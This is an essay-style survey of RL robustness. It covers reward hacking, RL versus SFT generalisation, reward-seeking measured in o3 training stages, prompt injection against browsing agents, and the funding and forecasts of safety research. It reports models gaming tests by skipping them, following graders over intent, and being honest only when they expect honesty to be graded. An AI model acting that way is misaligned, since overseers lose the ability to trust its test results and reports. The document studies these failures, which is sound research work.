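Automatic checks remove the reward model that an agent could exploit, but the agent can still pass a check without doing the task, for example by marking a program's difficult tests to be skipped. Researchers call this reward hacking. The start-up Gray Swan measured it in 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models cheated at least 10% of the time. Small rates add up over many decisions, as they did for the robot on the ledge.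 Over 100 such opportunities, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once at a rate of 0.8%, and a 98% chance at 4.1%.

### Fine-tuning and unfamiliar tasks

RL has compared well with supervised learning at handling distribution shift in language models. Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models with either RL or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a card game and a street navigation task, then tested them with different rules or images. In the card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The RL models coped with the new rules and images, while the SFT models tended to keep applying the old rules.

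RL also made the models better at recognising what was in the images, although the reward depended only on the outcome. But Chu and colleagues started RL from a model already trained with SFT, because without SFT the format of its answers was unstable. Their result therefore supports SFT followed by RL over SFT alone, but provides little evidence about RL by itself.

Ross and colleagues' work on imitation offers one possible reason. SFT trains a model on correct solutions that someone else wrote, just as the kart learned from laps without mistakes. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, including bad ones, by finding out which succeed.

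*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead looks for the reason in the training data, and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for SFT. Many RL algorithms already filter tasks in effect, because they compare each attempt at a task with the average of a group of attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no attempt differs from the average and the task contributes nothing to training. The model therefore learns only from tasks it can solve some of the time, whereas in SFT it learns from every example, including those far beyond its ability. If this filtering explains most of RL's advantage in generalisation, little of that advantage comes from reward itself.

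According to the same paper, SFT on a stronger model's answers can produce better reasoning than RL in fairly small models, although limited generalisation may still be a problem. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping. All of these tests also involve changed tasks rather than attacks, and a model that copes with a new card rule may still be easy to attack.

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but RL can cause this reasoning to drift into strange or apparently meaningless language. Koller proved that RLVR allows such drift without limit and that SFT does not. Intuitively, this is because RLVR gives the same reward for a final answer however odd the reasoning was, whereas SFT penalises departures from the example text. In experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn kinds of reasoning that they could not already produce. Koller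 also proved that limiting the drift limits the expected reward.

RL can change a model's behaviour well beyond the training tasks. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into an ordinary RL run. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, and training on health questions alone also reduced reward hacking. Hostile prompts that badly destabilised the ordinary model had much less effect on the model with trait training.

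Bad behavior learned in RL can also generalize, but not to every situation. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst RL tasks they could find, many of them easier to cheat on than to solve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary one at refusing harmful requests. However, it could comply when the researchers told it that they would grade the harmful request and made a grader visible. A safety test that did not mention grading would have missed this.

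### Models that follow the grader

The obvious explanation is that the model had learned to do whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. This resembles the goal misgeneralisation of the CoinRun agents, except that the unintended goal is to satisfy the reward process itself. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

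Such examples are hard to interpret, because a capable model may recognise planted text as a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on fake articles and textbooks they had written. One copy learned that graders reward one way of writing loops in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks.

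The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

If the first copy uses style $f$ in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If both use it equally often, the gap is 0. The gap is negative if the model follows the leadership rather than the grader. Reading a lot about one style should not alone create a gap, because both copies read about both styles.

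Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several stages of one o3 training run that included RL for capabilities but no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. When they tested conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, the gaps stayed small. So RL had not simply made the model more obedient to any authority in its training documents.

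The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified official reports. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty, while the early version's depended on this only a little. A good score on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model expected to be graded on honesty.

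Two checks support the measure. Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tasks, and this raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. On short programming tasks, the method also correctly identified whether Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please the user, the grader or the leadership. gpt-oss-120b is a released model and already had a gap of 33 points before Redwood's training, so the effect is evidently not confined to unfinished versions of o3.

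The effect may not be universal, though. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that it did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. This is one course project on one model, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways. But the o3 result also comes from a single run, which outsiders cannot repeat.

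### Why a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

Neither result explains why RL would make a model care about graders. Soubki and colleagues describe how a trait can spread during training although the reward never refers to it. They arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology, whose main term is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Here $z$ is 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and bars mark averages. Suppose a model begins half of its answers by working out how the grader will check them. These answers succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. If a training step weights each answer by its reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.1, so the share of answers with the trait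 rises from 50% to 60%. In tests on language models, the estimates closely tracked the observed changes.

A month later, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a related framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They want to replace verbal arguments about what RL encourages with measurements of the pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested the framework on different RL set-ups and models.

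*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that varied training is one such pressure. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start. A trick that works on 1% of tasks is reinforced only on those, but trying to please the grader may be reinforced on all of them. This result is awkward because more variety was the remedy for agents that memorised their levels in CoinRun and Procgen. Variety might also help explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, if OpenAI trained on a wider range of tasks, but nobody has tested this.

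Testing is harder when a model can recognise a test, though the evidence on how much this distorts results is mixed. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what many would expect. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

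Outsiders need access to the training run to look for reward-seeking, and they sometimes disagree with the developer about how much access to give. Apollo Research is responsible for checking whether OpenAI's training encouraged secret disobedience. In December 2026, Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was not giving the promised access, and Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented it. Infobae notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

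### Hostile text in web pages and files

An agent that browses the web or works through a user's files reads text written by strangers, some of whom write it to make the agent act against its user. This is an attack on the agent's observations, but the attacker doesn't need to tamper with a camera or sensor. The agent correctly reads hostile text that is really there. Similarly, KataGo's opponents could defeat it with legal moves.

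Current agents ignore most hostile text of this kind and resist it better than the first agents did, but none is fully reliable. An attacker can try many times, so even a low failure rate leaves a real risk. Companies therefore add protections outside the model by restricting what an agent may do, asking the user to approve important actions, and monitoring the agent's behaviour.

Resistance to hostile text is also harder to measure than resistance to altered images. Researchers who attack image classifiers can limit the change to each pixel, but limiting the number of words would mean little, because a short sentence can do more harm than a long document. Tseng and colleagues found that Go programs that stopped old attacks lost to new ones. Similarly, a language model that resists a fixed list of hostile texts may still fail against others. OpenAI now also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour,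 much as Gleave and colleagues trained opponents for their robots. In its tests of GPT-6.2, some of the hostile text comes from other agents, which make requests they have no authority to make.

### RL robustness or language-model robustness

Whether all of this counts as work on the robustness of RL is disputed, and the answer affects any count of papers. One argument for including it is that a coding agent receives observations, acts, changes its surroundings and works towards a reward, so its threat model has to specify the channel and timing of an attack, as a driving agent's does. Another is that methods from RL reappear in this work, such as learned opponents and planning for the worst of several possible rewards.

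One argument against counting this work as research on robust RL is that the weaknesses need not come from RL. Models follow hostile instructions because they learned from text to follow instructions, before any RL. Overoptimisation also appears in best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no RL. Under the definition of Leike and colleagues, overoptimisation is a specification problem because the agent's reward differs from the intended one, although the cause is a supervised reward model that fails on unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues discuss their results in terms of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and not in terms of robust RL. Recent robustness benchmarks for RL still consist mostly of simulated robots, vehicles and games.

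To judge whether a weakness comes from RL, it helps to ask whether it would disappear if developers trained the same model without RL. Susceptibility to hostile text would remain, so it is mainly a language-model problem. Reward-seeking is more plausibly an RL problem, because it grew during o3's RL run even though nobody was aiming for it. Supervised training can also produce reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues showed with their grader-pleasing model, but they had to write the examples for that purpose.

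## Growth in safety research and where the money went, 2019–2026

As developers began training language models with RL, AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, grew from a niche into a visible part of machine learning. Many early safety researchers worked on RL agents, so this growth could have brought more robustness research to RL and closed part of the gap with supervised learning. It could also have drawn researchers away from both agents and classifiers and towards language models. Counts of papers, staff and grants give some evidence of which of these happened.

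### From nine papers to 999

In 2026, a group of researchers had a language model classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

| Conference year | Labelled as safety | Percentage of the year's papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
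| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read only titles and abstracts. It sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from advanced or misaligned systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

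Random labelling errors cannot explain the rise. In 2019 the model labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so it wrongly included at most 0.33% of that year's papers. At that rate, errors would account for about 40 of the 999 papers labelled as safety in 2026. A systematic error is harder to rule out, because many ordinary papers on language models now use safety vocabulary, and the researchers accept that the boundary between safety and other papers is fuzzy.

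The totals also depend heavily on how safety is defined and which publications are counted. ETO, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, uses a much broader definition and counts English-language articles from all kinds of outlets. It finds 11,829 safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, about 21% of the world total. That implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide, nearly a hundred times the 585 safety papers at the three conferences in the same years. The American total rose by 66% over the period and the Chinese total by 365%, while the number of conference papers increased 41-fold.

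Adversarial robustness accounts for 298 of the 2,328 conference papers on safety, or 13%. It was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, overtook it in 2023 and now has 657 papers. The decline was only relative: just 114 safety papers of any kind came out before 2023, so at least 184 of the 298 on adversarial robustness came out in 2023 or later. Another 286 papers are on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, and 199 are on safeguards. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together make up a third of all the safety papers. Each paper is assigned a single topic, so a paper on attacks against chatbots could be counted under any of the three.

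None of this shows whether the gap between RL and supervised learning has closed. The list of topics has no entry for RL, and classical work on robust agents may be counted as reliability research and left out of the safety total. For example, a paper on keeping a simulated robot upright when its mass changes might be left out because it isn't about advanced or misaligned AI.

The classification also seems to omit most work on classifiers. By November 2019, Carlini's reading list linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. Many researchers published such work at these conferences, yet the language model found only nine safety papers of any kind that year, so it must have put most of the research on altered images in other categories. The classification is good evidence that research on advanced AI systems has grown, but it leaves out most of the literature on both classifiers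 and agents.

### Staff at safety organisations

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) measures the same growth by headcount. In 2022, McAleese had estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. The 2025 estimate was about 600, at 67 active organisations. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

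The list puts three organisations under "RL safety", with 29 staff between them, less than 5% of the total. Two started in 2016 and one in 2018, and the list includes no technical safety organisation devoted mainly to RL that was founded after that. Language-model safety has 14 active groups with 82 staff, and 12 of those groups started in 2020 or later. Interpretability has ten groups with 122 staff.

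The categories are crude, however. FAR.AI, the institute behind much of the work on attacking and defending KataGo, is listed under "miscellaneous", so its research on agents is not counted as RL safety. The staff numbers are also uncertain. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the three RL groups, commented that the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. With that correction, RL safety would still be about 6% of the total.

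The same commenter objected, more fundamentally, that McAleese had counted people at safety organisations rather than people working on safety. Many academics do such research without using the label, and the list leaves out many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed with the first point. The conference figures also support it, since the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold between 2022 and 2025 while the estimated staff only doubled.

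The conference classification also included a search of the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one. Papers without a link therefore account for about 800 of the 945 additional papers, or 85%. The search missed an estimated tenth of the links, and correcting for this would lower that share by only a point or two. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the papers without a link came mostly from universities and other companies.

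So if safety funders drew robustness research toward RL or away from it, they did so mostly by influencing people they did not pay.

### DARPA's programme for classifiers

In February 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a four-year programme on defending machine learning against attacks. Its call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), required every team building defences to work on still images and on audio, video or both. Work on defending systems that use RL was optional. Game theory and "agent models" were out of scope unless a team could show that they helped with the main problem.

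DARPA planned to consider detection, localisation, prediction and decisions as well as classification, and criticised existing research for concentrating on images. But the mandatory tests all concerned perception. DARPA also excluded robustness to general noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance. This made sense for a programme about deception, but it ruled out the large part of robust RL that deals with disturbances without an attacker.

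Another rule probably favoured classifiers without anyone intending it. Teams had to develop and test their defences using published attacks, and could not invent new ones for the purpose. Many attacks on image classifiers had been published, whereas the review by Behzadan and Munir had listed nine papers on attacks against RL agents a few months earlier. A team that wanted to defend agents would have had little to test against, which gave the field that was already well studied an advantage in getting more funding.

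The way DARPA scored defences was not an obstacle for RL. It defined the main score as

$$\frac{M-P}{N-P},$$

where $N$ is the accuracy of an undefended system without an attack, $P$ is its accuracy under attack, and $M$ is the accuracy of the defended system under attack. Suppose an attack cuts a classifier from 90% to 10%, and a defence brings it back to 34%. The defence has restored 24 of the 80 lost points, for a score of 0.3, the target for images in the first phase. The target for the last phase was 0.95, which here means 86% accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues' best classifier for colour photographs had kept 46%.

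The formula works just as well with returns. For the smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020, it gives 0.27 for the hopping robot and 0.42 for the two-legged walker. A programme for agents could therefore have used the same measure, which would have eased the problem that returns have no common scale.

DARPA (2019) budgeted $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal year 2019 and requested $17.2 million for 2020. It requested $10 million for 2024, when the programme was due to wind down, and nothing for 2025 (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). The amounts for 2019, 2020 and 2024, three of the programme's six fiscal years, total $33.3 million. For comparison, a single DARPA award for defences against deception gave the University of Maryland $3.1 million (UMIACS, *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising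 Threat of Attacks*).

GARD's results match its plan. The web page for the DARPA programme lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a software library for attacks and defences, a set of practice defences from Google, and a dataset of photographs for testing whether printed patches can fool object detectors. In March 2024, Matt Turek, a deputy director at the agency, described the programme using the examples of noise added to a sensor and of a sticker that makes a program misclassify a tank as a school bus. Neither involved a learned policy. GARD gave researchers working on classifiers shared tools that anyone could download, years before RL had comparable ones.

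### The money for autonomous machines

Some money did go to work on the safety of RL agents. Since fiscal year 2018, DARPA had also run Assured Autonomy, a programme to guarantee that learning systems operate safely in uncertain environments. In its budget documents, DARPA (2019) listed RL for control policies among the techniques that lacked such guarantees. Its plans for 2020 included monitors to detect when a system's surroundings had drifted from those it was trained in, a problem known as distribution shift.

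Assured Autonomy had a larger budget than GARD. It was budgeted $15.7 million for 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019, with a request of $25.6 million for 2020. Across 2019 and 2020, the two years when both programmes appear in the budget, Assured Autonomy's total, including the request, was $43.1 million, compared with $23.3 million for GARD.

How much of this reached RL is unclear. The programme also covered networks for perception and models that learn during operation, and it relied on formal verification, simulation and structured safety arguments about whole machines. Its researchers had little reason to use the term "adversarial examples". The keyword searches used to count robustness research could easily have missed their papers, so part of the apparent neglect of RL may be a difference in vocabulary. I doubt this explains most of the gap, since Demontis and colleagues found only a little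 over 50 papers when they looked specifically for attacks and defences in RL. But they were looking for security research, so they would also have missed work on assurance.

DARPA's later spending has moved closer to machines that act. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) answers questions from companies bidding to join an "AI red team" whose job is to find weaknesses in uncrewed ground and air vehicles. Testing a whole vehicle involves the sequence of decisions that a test on stored photographs leaves out. The red team may not target RL, however, because the easiest way to attack such a vehicle may still be to fool the classifier that processes its camera images.

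### Civilian grants and the British institute

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, made nearly the opposite choice from GARD. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals issued that February, it planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years in partnership with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. The call covered robustness, safe generalisation to unfamiliar settings, and the danger of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. It expressly excluded security against adversaries.

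Together, the two sets of rules left a gap in funding for robust reinforcement learning. Work on protecting a game-playing agent from altered observations was an optional extra under DARPA's GARD program and ineligible at NSF. Work on protecting an agent from unexpected friction fell outside GARD, but NSF would accept proposals for it four years later.

NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million in total, which Cooper (2024) dates to late June 2024. Sorted by the descriptions in the announcement, they look like this:

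| Main subject | Awards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, named in the title | 3 | Safety guarantees for agents that learn the whole spread of possible returns, not just the average |
| Other autonomous or control systems | 5 | A monitor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and steps in when needed |
| Generative AI | 2 | Mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from intended behaviour |
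| Unfamiliar data in general | 1 | Algorithms that detect inputs unlike those in training |

Eight of the 11 projects therefore concern systems that act on their surroundings. This is the clearest case of safety funding going to robustness work in or near RL, and it came a year and a half after ChatGPT turned most public attention to language models. The amounts are modest. No project could receive more than $1.5 million, so the three that name RL got at most $4.5 million in total. One of the three, at the University of Virginia, stress-tests existing autonomous-vehicle software with rare but realistic situations. Judging by its title, the project uses RL to help produce these situations and does not test RL itself.

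Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It is also the charitable funder that the conference papers credit most often. It is acknowledged in 120 safety papers, though these are only about one in twenty of the total, and the next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, is acknowledged in 10. These credits are weak evidence of which topics a funder preferred, because they don't show whether the grant paid for that piece of research or, say, for a student's living costs.

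The British government created the AI Security Institute in 2023. McAleese estimates that it has 50 technical staff, the most of any group on the list and more than the three RL safety groups combined, and another 25 people working on governance. McAleese classes it under evaluations, and it mainly evaluates general-purpose language models. Some of these models were trained heavily with RL, so the institute does study RL-trained systems, though not the robots and game players of the older literature.

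### Two accounts of what growth did

The first account, that safety funding brought robustness research to RL, is partly right. NSF's awards are one example of such funding, and the studies of KataGo by people at a safety organisation are probably the best-known evidence that an RL agent can be both superhuman and fragile. Groups devoted to RL safety existed by 2016, before the first attacks on deep policies. But the funding and staff numbers are small, and RL was optional in GARD, a large programme with "robustness" in its name.

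The second account is that growth pulled attention away from both classifiers and agents. The founding dates fit this account fairly well. Of the active technical groups on McAleese's list that started in 2020 or later, about two in five come under language-model safety or interpretability, and none comes under RL safety. The end of GARD also fits, because it left classifier research without one of its major funders. But a shift away from these fields would require researchers to have left them, and none of these counts tracks individual researchers from topic to topic. The number of adversarial robustness papers at the conferences rose after 2022, even as the topic's share of safety research fell.

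A safety researcher who chose to work on image and text models before the boom gave four reasons for staying out of RL. Good RL research needs a large RL group, and there wasn't one nearby. RL was a small area, with conferences smaller than some deep learning workshops at NeurIPS, so it was a poor place to recruit people to safety. Results from simple simulators seemed less likely to last. Finally, the safety community had already committed heavily to RL, so the researcher thought someone should try the alternative.

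The last reason is surprising given the paper counts. Robust RL was neglected in machine learning as a whole, but RL was once overrepresented within safety research. Safety research then grew from a few dozen papers a year to nearly a thousand, and the newcomers from outside the field who drove most of that growth diluted the early emphasis on RL. The existing groups could have become a small minority without any of them leaving RL.

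I find this version more convincing than either of the two accounts. It explains why RL safety has so few staff despite starting early, and why robustness lost its lead even though the number of papers on it grew. The second account is right about where new attention went, but there is little evidence that the older fields lost anything except the funding that stopped when GARD ended.

The conference papers are public, so a better test is possible. Someone could search all 55,794 abstracts for work on the robustness of agents, regardless of how the language model classified them, and divide each year's count by the number of RL papers that year. If, for example, there were 20 such papers among 400 on RL in 2019 and 60 among 1,200 in 2025, the count would have tripled while the share stayed at 5%, which would mean that interest in its robustness had grown only as fast as RL itself. A rising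 share would favour the first account, and a falling share would favour the second.

The answer would still depend on whether to include language models. The classification has 457 papers on alignment training (methods for making models behave as intended), and some of these presumably deal with reward models that fail under optimisation. The first account would look much stronger from 2023 onwards if those counted as research on robust RL. If only work on robots, vehicles and games counted, the evidence for that account would be a handful of grants and research on one board game.

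## Forecasts of robustness and research volume, 2020–2031

Forecasters have predicted how well image classifiers will do under attack and how many papers will appear on RL and on AI safety. Some have also debated whether robustness in general will catch up with capability. No published forecast seems to address how far the robustness of RL agents will trail that of classifiers. Such a forecast would need one measure for both fields, but RL returns have no common scale.

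These forecasts are only indirect evidence about the gap. If classifiers become robust more slowly than people expected, the gap may be closing, but it may be growing if agents improve even more slowly. The paper counts cover RL but do not separate robustness work from other research. The forecasts do show what informed people expected, and enough of the dates have passed to check several.

### A contest on four benchmarks

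In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the dataset of small colour photographs that Mądry and colleagues had used. The other three measured capability. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years.

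| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The miss was small, and the forecasters had given such a result a modest probability. On mathematics and the exams, the results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, though some looked more surprising than they should have because Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be.

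Commentators have cited the contest as a sign that safety is advancing more slowly than capability. The mathematics result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that a single system, Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50%, and that its result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, mathematics would have fallen short of its 12.7% forecast, just as robustness fell short of its own. The exam and video results still support the commentators' claim, but without mathematics the comparison rests on only two capability benchmarks and one robustness benchmark.

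In the second round, the best scores were 69.6% on mathematics and 86.4% on the exams. Hypermind's forecasters again guessed far too low on the exams. The forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines probability forecasts from its users, did well on both. Steinhardt did not score the robustness question that year. Capability forecasts have been fairly accurate since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with a forecast of 62% and a result of 82%.

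It is also unclear whose forecasts of robustness deserve the most weight. In 2023 Steinhardt ranked AI experts above "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions on AI and other global risks, found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

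### The CIFAR-10 record and the cost of matching people

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not reach the level forecast for June 2022 until 2023, when two papers reported 70.7% and 71.1%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then raised it to 74%. In these tests, the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255. Accuracy without an attack is close to 100%.

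That record appears to have stood for two years. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the Livermore network first in RobustBench's ranking. In July, *VanillaBench* drew 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the same ranking, the newest from 2024. The ranking includes only networks that someone has added, so a better one may exist elsewhere. But the standstill also fits with the resources that further progress would require, which Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate.

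They trained networks of eight sizes on artificial images from several generators and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs, and $B'$ and $E'$ also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither reduces $E'$. The formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect artificial images.

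Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record run used more than $10^{21}$ operations and 300 million artificial images, so closing the remaining gap of about 16 points would take up to a billion times as much computing. Part of the reason is adversarial training, where attacking each image in ten steps makes every update take nine times as much computing as an ordinary one.

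People also score only about 90% on the attacked images. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best network, and concluded that around 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. One photograph of a horse, for example, had changed so much that people no longer called it a horse. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would therefore score about 90%, which leaves 16 points to gain instead of 26. Some of the remaining errors come from these labels, so the contest's forecasters were predicting a score that partly reflects a flaw in the test.

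The figure of $10^{30}$ is a rough extrapolation. The largest network used to fit the formula had 316 million parameters and the largest dataset had 100 million images, both far smaller than such a run would require. The estimate also assumes today's training method, while Bartoldson and colleagues see better algorithms and network designs as the way to make progress. It is a good reason not to expect more computing alone to solve the problem, but not a basis for predicting a date.

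In 2019, Metaculus asked *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, a harder version of the problem in which the attacker is not limited to small pixel changes. In November 2025, the median of the 78 forecasters' combined prediction was 21 September 2026, with a 16.8% chance that it would take until after 2030. Many of these forecasts were evidently out of date, since the combined prediction still gave a 25% chance to dates before 18 August 2024, which had passed with the question still open. The median date has now passed too. Robustness against an unrestricted attacker is probably a long way off, because the best classifier still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under the much weaker attacks of RobustBench.

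Published defences may also be less robust than reported. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a paper from a leading security conference whose defended classifier seemed to become more accurate when attacked along the gradient that should have raised its loss. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. RobustBench's attacks can catch such cases, but RL long had no equivalent benchmark. That may be why there seem to be no forecasting questions about the robustness of agents.

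### Forecasting the number of papers

Since December 2020, Metaculus has asked how many papers on various AI subjects will appear on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. One question covers reinforcement learning, and another covers AI safety, interpretability and explainability together. In *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, the forecaster BellardiaLemonus compared the earliest forecasts with what happened. Each range in the table covers the middle 50% of the probability in the combined forecast.

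| Papers on | Period | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Mid-December 2020 to mid-June 2021 | 1,700 (1,500–2,000) | About 1,600 |
| RL | Mid-January 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 4,000 (3,800–4,300) | About 3,400 |
| Safety, interpretability or explainability | Mid-December 2020 to mid-June 2021 | 287 (239–339) | 260 |
| Safety, interpretability or explainability | Mid-January 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 583 (495–690) | 560 |

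All four forecasts were too high, but only the one for a full year of RL papers was far off. The forecast periods overlap, so the four results are not independent tests. The forecasters also expected 9,600 papers on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language), but the actual number was about 8,000. They seem to have expected the large fields to grow faster than they did.

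The longer questions have not yet ended.

| Papers on | Period | Median in BellardiaLemonus's essay | Latest available median |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | January 2021 to 1 January 2027 | 36,000 | 34,800 (October 2024) |
| RL | December 2020 to 1 January 2031 | 49,000 | Above 50,000 (closed February 2025) |
| Safety, interpretability or explainability | 2021 to the end of 2026 | 6,600 | 6,970 (October 2024) |
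| Safety, interpretability or explainability | February 2021 to February 2031 | 12,000 | 14,400 (October 2024) |

The last of these medians, from Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, interpretability or explainability will be published*, has a wide range around it, from 8,400 to 23,400. If RL output grows at a steady rate from 3,400 papers in 2021, a total of 34,800 by January 2027 implies growth of about 21% a year. The safety forecast to the end of 2026 implies about 29% a year. The forecasters therefore expected safety research to grow faster than RL research but remain much smaller.

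The RL forecasts to 2031 probably understate how many papers forecasters expected, because the question's scale stopped at 50,000 and they could not indicate how far above that the total would go. When BellardiaLemonus wrote their essay, the medians implied 36,000 papers in the first six years and only about 13,000 in the next four, or about 3,250 a year, which is fewer than in 2021. BellardiaLemonus could not think of a reason for a slowdown. The latest estimate recorded by Metaculus (2020) is "more than 50,000".

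The forecast of 29% growth a year in safety papers may also be much too low for work on advanced AI. At that rate, the annual number would have grown about 2.8-fold between 2021 and 2025, but the number of papers classed as safety at three leading conferences grew 24-fold. However, the two counts differ in scope, because the Metaculus count includes all work on explaining what a model does, which was already common in 2021.

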